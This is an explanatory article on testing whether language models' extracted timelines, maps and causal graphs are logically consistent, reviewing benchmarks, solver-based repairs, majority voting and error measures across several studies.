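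A text can leave open any subset of the thirteen relations between two time intervals, which gives 2^13 = 8,192 possible subsets, including the empty one. Cohen-Solal notes that checking whether a network of arbitrary subsets is consistent is NP-complete, while checking comparisons between single points in time takes polynomial time. *Temporal constraint networks* reports that checking durations is also NP-hard, even if each pair of times has at most two permitted ranges for the gap between them.

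Some alternatives don't make checking harder. For example, "before or meets" is the single comparison *A*⁺ ≤ *B*⁻. In *Reasoning about Temporal Relations*, Nebel and Bürckert showed that a selection is easy to check if each of its endpoint conditions contains at most one statement of the form *a* ≤ *b* or *a* = *b*, along with any number of the form *a* ≠ *b*. About 10% of all selections qualify, including the thirteen basic relations. "Before or after" does not, because it offers two orderings of different endpoints. They also showed that, unless P = NP, no larger class that includes all thirteen basic relations has a fast method.

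Allen's method of combining relations three events at a time finds every inconsistency in the easy class, but it can miss some when the alternatives are harder. Suppose four short meetings each took place at one, two or three o'clock, and no two were at the same time. Any three of the meetings fit, but the four together do not, as in the staffing puzzle with one worker too many.

Alternatives can also make a story consistent. In Dechter and colleagues' first version of the commuting example, John takes either a car or the bus, and Fred takes either a car or a carpool. The story is consistent because only the combination of bus and carpool is impossible.

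### Reading a timeline from a narrative

Checking a finished list of relations is usually easier than producing one. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues tested whether models can produce the list from a story. They wrote 360 English passages, mostly personal narratives set in Bangladesh, and labelled every pair of selected events with one of the thirteen relations. Each passage contains between 8 and 78 events, for a total of 101,880 pairs. Only 22 passages mention a year or a day of a month, so in the rest models had to work out the order from phrases such as "two weeks after".

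Five models received each passage with its list of events and had to return the whole table of relations in one answer. The table lists each pair of events twice, as A to B and as B to A. The team scored only the first direction and used the second to check consistency. Before querying any model, they fixed the prompt, the program that reads the answers, the main measure and seven predictions, though no outside party recorded the date when they did so.

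The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the thirteen relations, so a rare relation counts as much as a common one. Always answering "before" gets 60.7% of the pairs right but has a macro-F1 of only 0.058, because it scores zero on the other twelve relations.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Accuracy, all pairs | Share of pairs answered | Accuracy, answered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
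| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.270 | 0.452 | 0.600 | 0.753 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.215 | 0.350 | 0.481 | 0.728 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.128 | 0.328 | 0.577 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.119 | 0.202 | 0.345 | 0.585 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Always "before" | 0.058 | 0.607 | 1.000 | 0.607 |

Four models beat the constant answer on macro-F1, but none matched its accuracy over all pairs. The models were inexpensive (the whole experiment cost $8.84), so stronger ones may do better. Each model ran only once on each passage, so the variation in its scores between runs is unknown.

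### Rows with one symbol too many

Most of the unanswered pairs were due to formatting errors. Each row of the table had to contain one symbol per event. If a row had too many or too few symbols, the program could not match them to events and discarded the row. This happened to 18.3% of DeepSeek's rows and 42.3% of Qwen's. More than three quarters of DeepSeek's discarded rows were off by a single symbol.

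After seeing the results, Sakhawat and colleagues wrote a more tolerant program. Suppose a row should contain four relations and the model writes five: before, before, before, before, after. Dropping the last relation gives before, before, before, before. Dropping the first gives before, before, before, after. Both versions agree on the first three relations, so the program accepts those and leaves the fourth blank. It then fills any remaining blanks from the model's answer in the opposite direction, where there is one.

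This raised DeepSeek's share of answered pairs from 0.600 to 0.836 and GPT-6-Luna's from 0.481 to 0.870. DeepSeek's macro-F1 rose to 0.301, and its accuracy over all pairs rose to about 0.63, which is not statistically different from the accuracy of always answering "before". DeepSeek's recovered answers were as accurate as its others, so most of its original shortfall in accuracy came from miscounting columns. Asking for one row or one pair at a time might avoid this.

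The failures were concentrated in passages with many events. For a passage with 78 events, a model has to give 6,006 relations in one answer. DeepSeek answered at least 96.8% of pairs in passages with 8 to 15 events but only 33.6% in those with more than 40, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.494 to 0.132. Some of its answers to the largest passages hit the output limit. Its accuracy on the pairs it did answer fell less steeply, from 0.823 to 0.686. In a regression that included the number of events and the number of words, only the number of events predicted performance.

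### Overlaps and flashbacks

No model scored above an F1 of 0.07 on "overlaps" or its converse, while DeepSeek reached 0.65 on "before". "Overlaps" differs from "before" only in that the first event was still going on when the second began. Stories seldom state when an event ended, and DeepSeek labelled 24% of the overlapping pairs "before".

An earlier benchmark suggests that models find it harder to infer from a story when events start and end than to judge how the events relate once the years are given. *ChronoSense* (Islakoglu and Kalo, 2025) gave models the start and end years of two events and asked whether a particular relation held. GPT-4o was right on 88.4% of the "overlaps" questions. Guessing would get half of these right, and the models differ, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

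Flashbacks caused another kind of error. The event list usually followed the order of the narration, so an event told late appeared late in the list even if it had happened first. DeepSeek was right on 74% of the "before" and "after" pairs it answered when both the narration and the list put the later event first, and on 91% to 92% otherwise. Gemini depended more on the list. Its accuracy was 38% or lower whenever the list put the later event first, whatever the order of the narration. A tester could shuffle the event list to check whether a model relies on the story or on the list's order.

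Sakhawat and colleagues had expected many errors on distant pairs to be failures to combine correct answers, such as correctly placing A before B and B before C but then placing A after C. Such cases made up only 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors on pairs at least two sentences apart, with blanks counted as errors, and a smaller share for the other models. When DeepSeek got a pair right, its other correct answers implied the relation 78% of the time. The errors therefore seem to come from misreading the text rather than faulty deduction, which limits what a solver can correct.

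### Errors in the answer key

The same loop test showed that 32 of the 360 hand-made timelines in the answer key are impossible. In all 640 conflicts in these timelines, A meets B, B meets C, and A meets C. But if A ends when B starts and B ends when C starts, the whole of B falls between A and C, so A must be before C.

A model that gave the logically required answer for such a pair lost a point. Without the 32 passages, DeepSeek's macro-F1 rises from 0.270 to 0.290 and the ranking of the models stays the same. Treating "meets" as "before" throughout doesn't change the ranking either. Other errors may remain, because on 665 pairs at least four models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The most common disagreement was again "before" against "meets". The team has not yet measured how often two people would label the pairs the same way, so the scores can't show how far the models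 are from human performance.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

DeepSeek almost never contradicted itself, although 24.7% of its answers were wrong. When it answered a pair in both directions, the two answers disagreed in 0.3% of cases, compared with 6.4% for GPT-6-Luna, 21.3% for Gemini and 37.6% for Qwen. When it answered every scored pair in a passage, the resulting timeline was possible 87.6% of the time.

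This is partly because a model can write the second half of the table by reversing the first. If it wrongly concludes that A came before B, it will then write that B came after A, and the two answers will agree. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that the model reversed its answers carefully than that it worked out each one separately from the story.

Many wrong timelines are also consistent. A model that always answers "before" is consistent, because this places the events in the order they are listed. Reversing a correct timeline turns every "before" into "after" but leaves the timeline consistent.

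Sakhawat and colleagues then tested whether enforcing consistency would correct the errors. For each passage, a solver searched for a possible timeline that kept as many of the model's answers as it could. Accuracy over all pairs rose by 6 to 14 points for the four main models, but nearly all the gain came from pairs the models had left blank, which the solver had to fill in. On the pairs the models had answered, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for DeepSeek and by at most 2.5 points for any of the four.

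Filling the blanks did not require logic. When the team wrote "before" in every blank and changed nothing else, accuracy rose further than with the solver, for every model:

| Model | Original accuracy | After the solver's repair | Blanks filled with "before" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.452 | 0.591 | 0.702 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.328 | 0.417 | 0.582 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.202 | 0.295 | 0.594 |

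Macro-F1 was also higher with the simple rule. Without that comparison, the experiment would have seemed to show that consistency improves accuracy, so any test of a repair method that fills gaps should include the same comparison.

The design favoured a small effect on answered pairs, because the solver was set to change as few of them as possible. The solver also had no information about which answers were doubtful. Of the answered pairs it changed, 22% to 55% went from wrong to right, depending on the model.

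The five models in this study rank in the same order by how rarely they contradicted themselves as by macro-F1, so consistency still gave some indication of performance. But five models is a small sample, and an older study found the reverse among its models.

Kougia, Sedova and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing zero-shot temporal relation extraction on clinical notes using temporal consistency*, tested models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on hospital discharge summaries. For each pair of events, they asked five yes-or-no questions, one per possible relation. Consistent answers would include exactly one yes per pair and fit together across each triple of events. The most consistent set-up was Llama 2 with all five questions in one prompt, which gave consistent answers for 82% of triples. Its F1 was only 0.367, barely above the 0.348 from assuming that events happened in the order of the text.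 When the same model received the questions separately, its answers were consistent for only 60% of triples, but its F1 was 0.615, the best of any model in the study that didn't use the text-order rule.

Forcing the answers to be fully consistent left the first score almost unchanged and lowered the second from 0.615 to 0.549. This drop is less worrying than it might seem, because when asked separate questions, Llama 2 often answered yes to several relations for one pair, which gave it several chances to include the right one. The repair allowed only one answer per pair, so recall fell from 0.710 to 0.549, while precision stayed at 0.549. The paper's printed rules also list "includes" as its own converse, instead of "is included". If the solver used that rule, some of its repairs were wrong.

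### When enforcing consistency helps

A solver can do more with an estimate of the model's confidence in each answer. Eirew, Bar and Dagan (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, had GPT-4o write a timeline in ordinary prose, then label all the pairs in a document at once. They ran this five times, counting each run as a vote for the labels it produced. A solver then selected the consistent set of labels with the most total votes.

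Suppose all five runs place A before B and B before C, but three place A after C and two place A before C. Majority voting across the runs keeps "A after C", which creates a loop. Changing that answer to "A before C" gives a consistent timeline with 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 votes. Keeping "A after C" would require reversing one of the other two relations, for a total of only 5 + 0 + 3 = 8 votes.

Eirew and colleagues tested this on OmniTemp, a collection of 30 news summaries in which three annotators had labelled every pair of 15 to 18 main events. The labels were before, after, equal and vague, and concerned only when events started, so the task was much simpler than choosing among thirteen relations. These are the results on the ten test documents, with averages per document for contradictions, time and cost:

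| Method | F1 | Contradictions | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair at a time | 67.2 | 29 | 420 | $0.70 |
| All pairs at once | 62.3 | 10 | 60 | $0.03 |
| Prose timeline first, then all pairs | 68.5 | 7 | 70 | $0.03 |
| Five runs, majority vote | 72.4 | 9 | 350 | $0.15 |
| Five runs, solver | 74.5 | 0 | 354 | $0.15 |

Asking the model for all the pairs at once reduced both contradictions and cost, but it improved F1 only when the model wrote a prose timeline first. Majority voting raised F1 further but still left nine contradictions per document. The solver is guaranteed to remove those contradictions but not to raise F1, so its gain in F1 is better evidence that it helps. F1 rose by 2.1 points over majority voting on OmniTemp and by 2.8 to 5.0 points on three other datasets.

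Eirew and colleagues ran the majority-vote and solver versions only once each, with a single model that is now old. When they added the same solver to a model trained for the task, F1 changed by between −1.4 and +2.0 points, depending on the dataset. The votes measure only how much the runs disagree. If all five runs misread a flashback in the same way, the wrong order gets five votes, and the solver will change it only if it conflicts with other answers.

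## Checking maps and causal chains

A description of a place can fail in the same way as a timeline. Suppose a village guide contains these claims:

- The chapel is northeast of the mill.
- The inn is northwest of the chapel.
- The mill is northeast of the inn.

Each claim combines two simpler ones, one about east and west and one about north and south. The mill is west of the chapel and the inn is west of both, so the order from west to east is inn, mill, chapel. But the mill is also south of the chapel, the chapel south of the inn, and the inn south of the mill. These north-south claims form a loop, so no map can show all three original claims, although any two of them can be shown together.

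As with a timeline, a program can draw arrows and look for loops, here with one graph for each axis. It repeatedly deletes every place that no arrow points to, along with the arrows leaving it. If everything disappears, there is no loop. Otherwise, the program picks any remaining place and follows the arrows backwards until it reaches a place for the second time. The claims behind that loop are a minimal conflict, because dropping any one of them turns the loop into an ordinary sequence. If neither axis has a loop, a map exists, and the program can use each place's rank from west to east and from south to north as its coordinates.

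The check depends on what the direction words mean. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) divide the compass into quarters, so that "east" covers every bearing from 45° to 135°. A village 10 km east and 8 km north is then "east". The loop check still works for such claims if the program turns both axes by 45 degrees. It also requires that the places don't circle the globe, since London is east of New York, Tokyo is east of London, and New York is east of Tokyo across the Pacific.

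### Distances

The triangle inequality states that the direct distance between two places cannot exceed the length of a detour through a third. Distances of 100 km from A to B, 100 km from B to C, and 250 km from A to C therefore cannot all be correct, although any two of them can be.

Checking places three at a time can still miss a conflict. Suppose four towns, A, B, C and D, are each 100 km from the other three. Any three of them fit on a flat map as the corners of an equilateral triangle. The fourth would have to be 100 km from every corner, but the only point equally far from all three is the centre, about 58 km from each. The six distances are a minimal conflict because removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. Without the distance between C and D, for example, those two towns can lie on opposite sides of the line from A to B, about 173 km apart.

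This conflict assumes straight lines and exact figures. If "100 km" can mean anything from 83 to 118 km, the towns fit at the corners of a square. If the distances are by road, all four towns could lie 50 km from one central crossroads. *An Inductive Bias for Distances* (2020) notes that some sets of distances obey the triangle inequality but cannot fit in ordinary space with any number of dimensions. The towns and their crossroads are an example, because the crossroads would have to be the midpoint of the straight line between every pair of towns. A tester who treats road distances as straight-line distances will therefore report false conflicts.

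A program can convert directions and distances into coordinates and add them up to find where a route ends. Language models have been poor at this. In *TurnBack* (2025), one route went 100 metres west, then turned right and went 300 metres, ending northwest of the start. GPT-4o placed the end to the southwest. On 300 easy routes, it gave the right final direction only about half the time.

### Counting the answers that have to change

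A loop shows that a set of answers is inconsistent, but not how badly. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, measured this by counting the answers that would have to be reversed before all loops vanished. They asked models to compare every two items on a list, in both orders, so a list of 20 items gives 380 questions. The score is

inconsistency = (answers to reverse) / (*N*(*N* − 1)/2),

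where *N* is the number of items. The bottom line is half the number of questions, because no set of answers needs more reversals than that. If an order disagrees with more than half of the answers, the opposite order disagrees with fewer than half.

Suppose a model says that, in the warehouse report, the fire came before the alarm, the alarm before the guard, and the guard before the fire, and gives matching answers when each question is reversed. To make the order consistent, two of its six answers have to change, those about the guard and the fire. The score is twice the share of answers that have to be reversed, which here is 2/3, or 67%. A model that answers "before" to every question scores 100%, since it puts A before B and also B before A. For 20 items, random guessing would score about 80%, by a rough calculation.

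Finding the smallest number of reversals is NP-complete, and 20 items have more than two billion billion possible orders. Lin and colleagues therefore sort the items by how many arrows point to each one and count the answers that disagree with that order. Their score is an upper bound because a better order may exist. For 20 items they could have computed it exactly, because a program can find the best order for each of the roughly one million subsets, starting with the smallest. The approximation is more useful for their longest list, which has 51 items.

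### Dates, states, invented maps and families

Lin and colleagues tested 12 models on the release dates of works of art, the birth dates of historical figures, and the positions of US cities and states. They also invented a map of 20 places and a family of 11 people, so that models could not rely on memory. These are some of the scores, in per cent, with the east-west axis first and the north-south axis second:

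| Model | Births of early figures | US states | Invented map, coordinates | Invented map, chain | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 0.7 / 1.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3.2 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.5 | 0.4 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 | 26.7 / 26.2 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.9 / 1.9 | 0 / 0 | 72.7 / 72.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.1 | 79.5 / 79.0 | 62.6 / 72.7 | 70.4 / 80.7 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.9 | 88.2 / 24.0 | 59.5 / 30.1 | 76.2 / 76.9 | 68.6 |

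No model was fully consistent on every test. Qwen3-235B did badly despite its size. Even o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, would need 28 of its 380 answers about early figures reversed to be consistent. One cause Lin and colleagues found was that a model might recall different dates for the same event in different questions.

Many models also made mistakes comparing western longitudes, which are negative numbers such as −82 and −91. This may explain why Llama-3-8B did so much worse from east to west than from north to south. But the score detects this mistake only when a model makes it some of the time. A model that always made it would score zero, because its answers would consistently describe a mirror image of the United States.

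On the invented map, GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on how the prompt described the places' locations. It made no errors when given coordinates. When the prompt gave each place's distance east and north of one central place, its two error scores were about 5% and 4%. They rose to about 73% and 72% when the prompt linked the places in a chain, locating each relative to the one before. Comparing the two ends of the chain requires adding up 19 steps. On the same chain, o4-mini's error scores were 0% and 3%.

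It isn't entirely clear what the figures for the invented map measure. Under the paper's formula, the score is the share of wrong answers when the prompt determines the answer to every comparison. But guessing would get about half of the comparisons wrong on each axis, so GPT-4o's 73% would be worse than guessing. If the figures count reversals instead, 73% is slightly better than guessing. This interpretation also fits GPT-4o's scores of 76% and 74% under the energy method described below, which counts reversals.

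Kinship claims must also fit together. A father's father is a grandfather, nobody is their own ancestor, and a person cannot be a grandfather in one answer and a grandmother in another. DeepSeek-R1 broke the last rule by calling one person the great-grandfather of Z and the grandmother of X. Lin and colleagues say the ten relations in the prompt determine the whole tree, but this is true only if no one has children with more than one partner. The prompt includes the facts that W is D's daughter and that D and A have a son, but not that W is A's daughter. A model that treated W as A's stepdaughter would therefore lose points without contradicting anything.

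Lin and colleagues also gave models chains of directions that could not all be true and asked them either to answer a question or to report the inconsistency. o4-mini reported the inconsistency in 99% of the 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and GPT-4o in 15%. A model that called every chain inconsistent would have scored 100%, and the rate of false alarms is unknown because Lin and colleagues give no results for consistent chains in this test.

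### Two ways to repair the answers

The graph method treats the model's answers as arrows between items and reverses some of them to remove loops. It finds groups of items in which you can get from any item to any other by following the arrows. All loops lie inside these groups, so answers that link different groups can stay. Within each group, the method puts the items in order and reverses every arrow that points backwards.

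The energy method starts from positions on a line, which are consistent by construction, and moves them to fit the answers. For each answer that item *i* comes before item *j*, the penalty is

max(0, 1 + *x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>j</sub>),

where *x* is an item's position. As in the training of SC-Energy, the penalty disappears once the gap is at least 1. The program moves the items step by step to lower the total. A loop of three answers always costs at least 3, because the positions cancel when we add up the three expressions. The total can therefore reach zero only if the answers contain no loops.

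To test the energy method, Lin and colleagues reversed random answers in a correct list of US state positions. The method recovered nearly the whole order when they reversed few answers, and its errors grew steadily as they reversed more. Correct answers can override random errors more easily than a model's own errors, which may all be biased in the same direction.

The two methods gave similar scores overall, with a correlation of 0.98, but not in every case. For DeepSeek-V3 with coordinates, the graph method gave an east-west score of 51% and the energy method gave 10%. If both scores measure reversals, the lower one is closer to the true minimum, and the graph method greatly overstated the inconsistency.

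A map can still be wrong after its contradictions have been removed. GPT-4o's repaired map of the states resembled the real one, but the one from Qwen2-7B, a small model, was close to random. Teaching models the facts did not make them consistent either. After Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on dates and coordinates, its accuracy on the positions of states rose from 27% to 96%, but its inconsistency stayed at about 33%.

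### Newer spatial tests

Tests suggest that combining directions remains difficult for many models. In *QSTRBench*, Cohn and Blackwell (2026) gave 32 models two relations and asked which relations could follow. For example, if X is northeast of Y and Y is northwest of Z, then X is farther north than Z but could be east or west of it. Every model did better than guessing, but none answered all the questions correctly. Each question tests a single step, so the results don't show how often a whole map would contain a loop.

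Translating text into logic helps with longer chains but doesn't solve the problem. Cohn and Blackwell describe an earlier benchmark, DecompSR, with chains of up to 100 steps. Accuracy fell as chains got longer even when a program did the reasoning, because the model still had to translate every sentence correctly.

*SpatialText* (2026) found that models understood individual relations but failed to combine them into one layout. According to *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), models that make errors in chains of relations often get one axis right and the other wrong, so it makes sense to report the two axes separately. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) scores the maps that models write by counting missing places, invented places, invented links and flipped relations. Separate counts are useful because a flipped relation can create a loop, while a missing place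 cannot.

A low "consistency" score can reflect wrong answers as well as contradictory ones. Radouane and colleagues asked small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, about the positions of British electoral wards. They paired each question with its opposite, such as whether one ward is east or west of another. The models had moderate accuracy on multiple-choice questions but low consistency on the paired ones. However, a pair counts as consistent only if both answers are correct, so a model that places a ward on the wrong side both times gets no credit, even though its answers agree.

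Models that see enough separate spatial relations can learn a coherent map from them. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on distances and bearings between 1,024 invented places. After training on 80% of the pairs, it predicted the distances between the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%, so those distances could rarely contradict each other by much. But the model had seen hundreds of thousands of relations on one map, far more than the dozen a reader gets from a travel guide.

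### Checks for causes

Causal claims allow four main checks.

Suppose a power cut caused a pump to fail, the failure caused a flood, and the flood caused the same power cut. These claims form a loop, which the program that finds loops in a map can detect. The check needs only the premise that each cause begins before its effect, since the power cut would then have to begin before itself. It doesn't have to assume that a cause of a cause is itself a cause, which is doubtful. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and so survives, few people would say that the boulder saved the hiker's life.

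If a cause must start before its effect, a tester can also combine causal claims with a timeline. "The strike caused the shortage", "the shortage caused the price rise" and "prices rose before the strike began" form a loop, although the third claim is only about timing. Each causal arrow should run from the start of the cause to the start of the effect, since a cause can continue after its effect has begun. Careless extraction of claims can produce false conflicts. In "shops ran out of bread last week because of next week's strike", the cause is the announcement of the strike, which came before the shortage.

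**Enabling conditions.** An effect also needs the conditions that make it possible. Suppose a report states that an electric heater started a fire at 15:00, that the heater runs only on mains power, and that the mains power was off from 14:00 to 16:00. Any two of these claims are compatible, but not all three. The tester often has to supply a claim like the second one as a premise.

**Signs.** If A raises B and B lowers C, then A lowers C along that path. A path lowers its final quantity if it contains an odd number of "lowers" steps. Fertiliser in a lake raises the growth of algae, and algae lower the oxygen in the water, so this path lowers oxygen. A text can also state that fertiliser raises oxygen overall without contradicting itself, because fertiliser might also affect oxygen by another path. Adding the premise that there is no other path makes the text contradictory. The rule assumes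 that each effect has the same direction at every level of its cause. If a small dose of a drug raises alertness and a large dose lowers it, one sign cannot describe the effect.

### When a causal loop is legitimate

Higher prices lead workers to demand higher wages, and higher wages lead firms to raise prices. This loop is a good description of inflation because "prices" and "wages" are kinds of events that happen repeatedly. With dates added, the loop becomes a chain in which prices in 2024 affect wages in 2025, which affect prices in 2026. A loop that returns to the same event is still impossible. For example, the price rise of March 2025 cannot have caused an April pay deal that caused that same price rise.

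The list of claims has to show whether each cause is a dated event or a kind of event. If extraction reduces "the March price rise" and "the price rise in June" to "price rise", it can create a causal loop that isn't in the text. A tester who wants to allow feedback can run the loop check only on dated events.

### Causal graphs built pair by pair

There is little direct evidence on causal chains. Most experiments give a model a list of variables and assemble its answers into a graph. This tests the model's general knowledge rather than an account it has written. None of the experiments below tests the signs of causal links or enabling conditions.

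Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, asked models about every pair of variables in graphs that experts had drawn. GPT-4's answers contained no loops for two graphs, one with five variables and one with eight. They contained one loop for a graph about Alzheimer's disease and 15 for one about Covid-19. For each of two larger graphs, one about heart disease in babies and one about nerve pain, they contained more than 10,000 loops.

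These counts greatly exaggerate the number of mistakes. Suppose 20 variables have a fixed order and each one causes all the later ones. Reversing only the arrow from the first to the last creates 262,143 loops, because every indirect route from the first variable to the last now leads back to the first. Lin and colleagues' method would count this as one arrow to reverse, which is a better measure of how much is wrong.

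Asking about two variables at a time also makes it hard to separate direct from indirect causes. If smoking damages the lungs and that damage causes respiratory disease, even a perfect expert might draw an arrow straight from smoking to the disease. The extra arrow cannot create a loop, because it points the same way as the chain. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore prefer to ask experts for the order of causes instead of the exact links. A perfect expert always gets the order right, so if the true graph has no feedback and the answers form a loop, at least one answer has the wrong direction.

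Their alternative is to ask about three variables at a time:

1. The model receives three variables and draws the arrows among them, with an instruction to avoid loops.
2. It does this for every group of three. With 20 variables there are 1,140 groups, and each pair appears in 18 of them.
3. For each pair, the method takes a majority vote among "A causes B", "B causes A" and "no link". A stronger model breaks ties.
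4. If loops remain, a program removes the arrows on which the votes were most divided.

On the smaller graphs, this left no loops. On the two larger graphs, GPT-3.5 still produced at least 391 and 772 loops before the last step. A graph can contain a loop even if no group of three nodes does, as when A causes B, B causes C, C causes D and D causes A.

After the remaining loops were removed, 10 of the 20 variables in the heart disease graph had no links, although every variable in the true graph has at least one. The result differed from the true graph by 28 missing, extra or reversed links. An empty graph also has no loops and would differ by only 25, the number of links in the true graph. For nerve pain, the method's graph differed by 24 links, and an empty graph would differ by 25. The links that remained mostly pointed the right way, but the repair made the graphs consistent largely by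 reducing the number of causal claims.

People made similar mistakes. Vashishtha and colleagues gave four small graphs to 15 volunteers with no training in causal analysis. When asked about pairs of variables, the volunteers produced an average of three loops on one graph and 0.67 on another. They produced none when asked about groups of three, though the comparison favours groups of three because an oracle that knew the true graph settled ties. Asking models about groups of four brought their graphs closer to the true ones in all three cases tested, but doubled the number of questions for 11 variables.

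Newer models also confuse cause and effect. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, tested 12 open models on six graphs with about 2.5 million questions. When the true link ran from B to A, the models answered that A directly causes B in 36.0% of cases, compared with 28.2% for pairs with no causal path from A to B and no direct link back. When they stated a confidence for these errors, it was usually at least 80%. Each question covered only one direction, so a model could create a loop by answering that A causes B and that B causes A. Kumar and colleagues didn't count these loops, so their frequency is unknown.

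They also offered four of the models a choice among "A causes B", "B causes A" and "no direct link". This format rules out two-variable loops, but it made only one model's graphs more accurate overall. On the largest graph, Llama-3.3-70B drew an arrow between 91% of the pairs that had no link, and it missed every true link that ran from the second variable named to the first. A model that always chooses the first variable as the cause produces a graph with no loops, just as a timeline has no loops when every answer is "before".

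The closest evidence on causal accounts comes from *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (Allein and Moens, 2026). Allein and Moens took pairs of causes and effects from social media posts about climate change and had models supply the steps between them. Loops were more frequent when they merged chains from several models. For example, a chain from drought through crop failure to migration and another from migration through forest clearing to drought could form a loop when merged, even though neither contains one on its own.

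Such a loop may not be an error, because it links kinds of events rather than single events, and the climate has real feedback. Loops in some medical graphs may also be correct, since inflammation and leaking blood vessels may worsen each other. These studies assume that the correct graph has no loops, so their results can't distinguish contradictions from real feedback.

Naming also affects the count. One of Allein and Moens's methods stops a model from reusing words that already appear in its chain. A chain that contains "heavy rainfall" therefore can't return to "heavy rainfall", but it can still reach "intense precipitation" a few steps later. The loop remains, but a program that compares names won't find it.

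### Breaking a causal loop

Some systems ask a model to repair the loops. A prompt in *Augur* (2025) gives the model all the arrows and has it find the loops, choose the weakest arrow in each and justify removing it. A program can find loops exactly, so it seems better to leave the model only the choice of which arrow to remove. *CauTion* (2026) shows the model the uncertain arrows on a loop and lets it remove or reverse them. It also asks the model about each direction twice, in opposite framings, and keeps only answers that agree.

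Agreement across prompts can help identify doubtful arrows. For the larger models in their experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept only arrows that at least four of five prompts supported. This removed 45% of the arrows and raised the share of correct ones from 25% to 33%. Since two thirds of the remaining arrows were still wrong, agreement is useful for deciding which arrows to check first but doesn't establish that an arrow is correct. Reversing an arrow to remove one loop can also create another, so the program has to check the whole graph again after every change.

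## Comparing a model's answers to repeated and linked questions

A tester can also question a model directly instead of checking a text it has written. The tester can ask the same question many times and compare the answers, or ask different questions whose answers constrain one another. Only these linked questions test joint consistency, but repeated questions are easy to mistake for such a test because the best-known method that uses them is called "self-consistency".

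### Majority voting over samples

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, a method that samples several answers from a model and keeps the most common one. The model writes out its reasoning each time. Choosing the most common answer helps because different lines of reasoning often lead to the same right answer, while wrong answers tend to differ. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, found that the method improved both reasoning and the recall of facts. GPT-4o reached 89% with it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

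But the vote settles each question separately, so the winning answers need not fit together. Suppose a tester asks a model three questions about the warehouse fire, and three runs give these answers:

| | Was the fire door locked? | Was the alarm off? | Was the door locked and the alarm off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Run 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

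Each run is consistent, but the majority answers can't all be true together. If the model gives these three sets of answers equally often, even 3,000 runs will almost certainly produce the same majority answers.

Committees face the same problem. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule avoids it without giving something else up. Suppose a group of two or more people votes on two independent statements and on whether both are true. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

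- It works for any consistent answers the members might give.
- It counts all members equally.
- It decides every statement by the same standard, using only the votes on that statement.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of answers.

One way to resolve the inconsistency is to vote only on the door and the alarm and derive the third answer from the results. This gives three yeses, although two of the three runs denied that both were true. Another is to choose the consistent set of answers with the most votes in total, as Eirew and colleagues did for timelines. This produces a tie here, because each run's set of answers gets five votes.

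The paradox disappears if the program reports the proportion of runs in which each claim was true, instead of rounding it to yes or no. The door was locked in two thirds of the runs, the alarm was off in two thirds, and both were true in one third. These proportions are coherent as probabilities, as are those from any set of runs that are each consistent.

On the case files from Salla and colleagues, voting over 20 samples per question raised DeepSeek-R1's share of jointly satisfiable bundles only from 0.56 to 0.63 and took 2.75 times as long as answering directly. A single run of step-by-step reasoning reached 0.60. Voting had the highest single-question accuracy of any method tested (0.86), but the solver-based repair made far more bundles satisfiable in less time.

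The other four models showed the same pattern, with voting adding three or four points to the result of a single reasoning run. Some of this small gain probably comes from better accuracy on individual questions, since a bundle with no wrong answers is always consistent.

Salla and colleagues also describe a form of voting that takes answers to other questions into account, though they report no results for it. For each question, the program translates every sampled answer into a formula, discards those that conflict with the answers already accepted, and votes among the rest. If at least one sample survives for every question, the accepted formulas are jointly satisfiable.

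With this method, the order of the questions can determine the outcome. If the program asks about the door, then the alarm, then both, it accepts two yeses and has to answer yes to the third question. If it starts with the question about both, it accepts "no", then accepts that the door was locked, and has to conclude that the alarm was on. An early mistake can therefore rule out correct answers to later questions. The program also needs a fallback, such as "unknown", for when every sample conflicts with the accepted answers.

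### Using repeated answers to detect errors

Repeated answers can also help find errors. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023, has a model write a passage and then several more from the same prompt. It checks how well the extra passages support each sentence of the first. If the first passage gives someone's birth year as 1936 and the others give 1928 and 1941, the year is probably a guess.

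A model can also repeat the same mistake every time. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, try to change such answers by putting an irrelevant sentence on a related topic before the question. For example, a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle precedes an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collect 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with added sentences, then measure how much the two sets differ. A smaller difference gives a higher score, which they call cross-contextual consistency.

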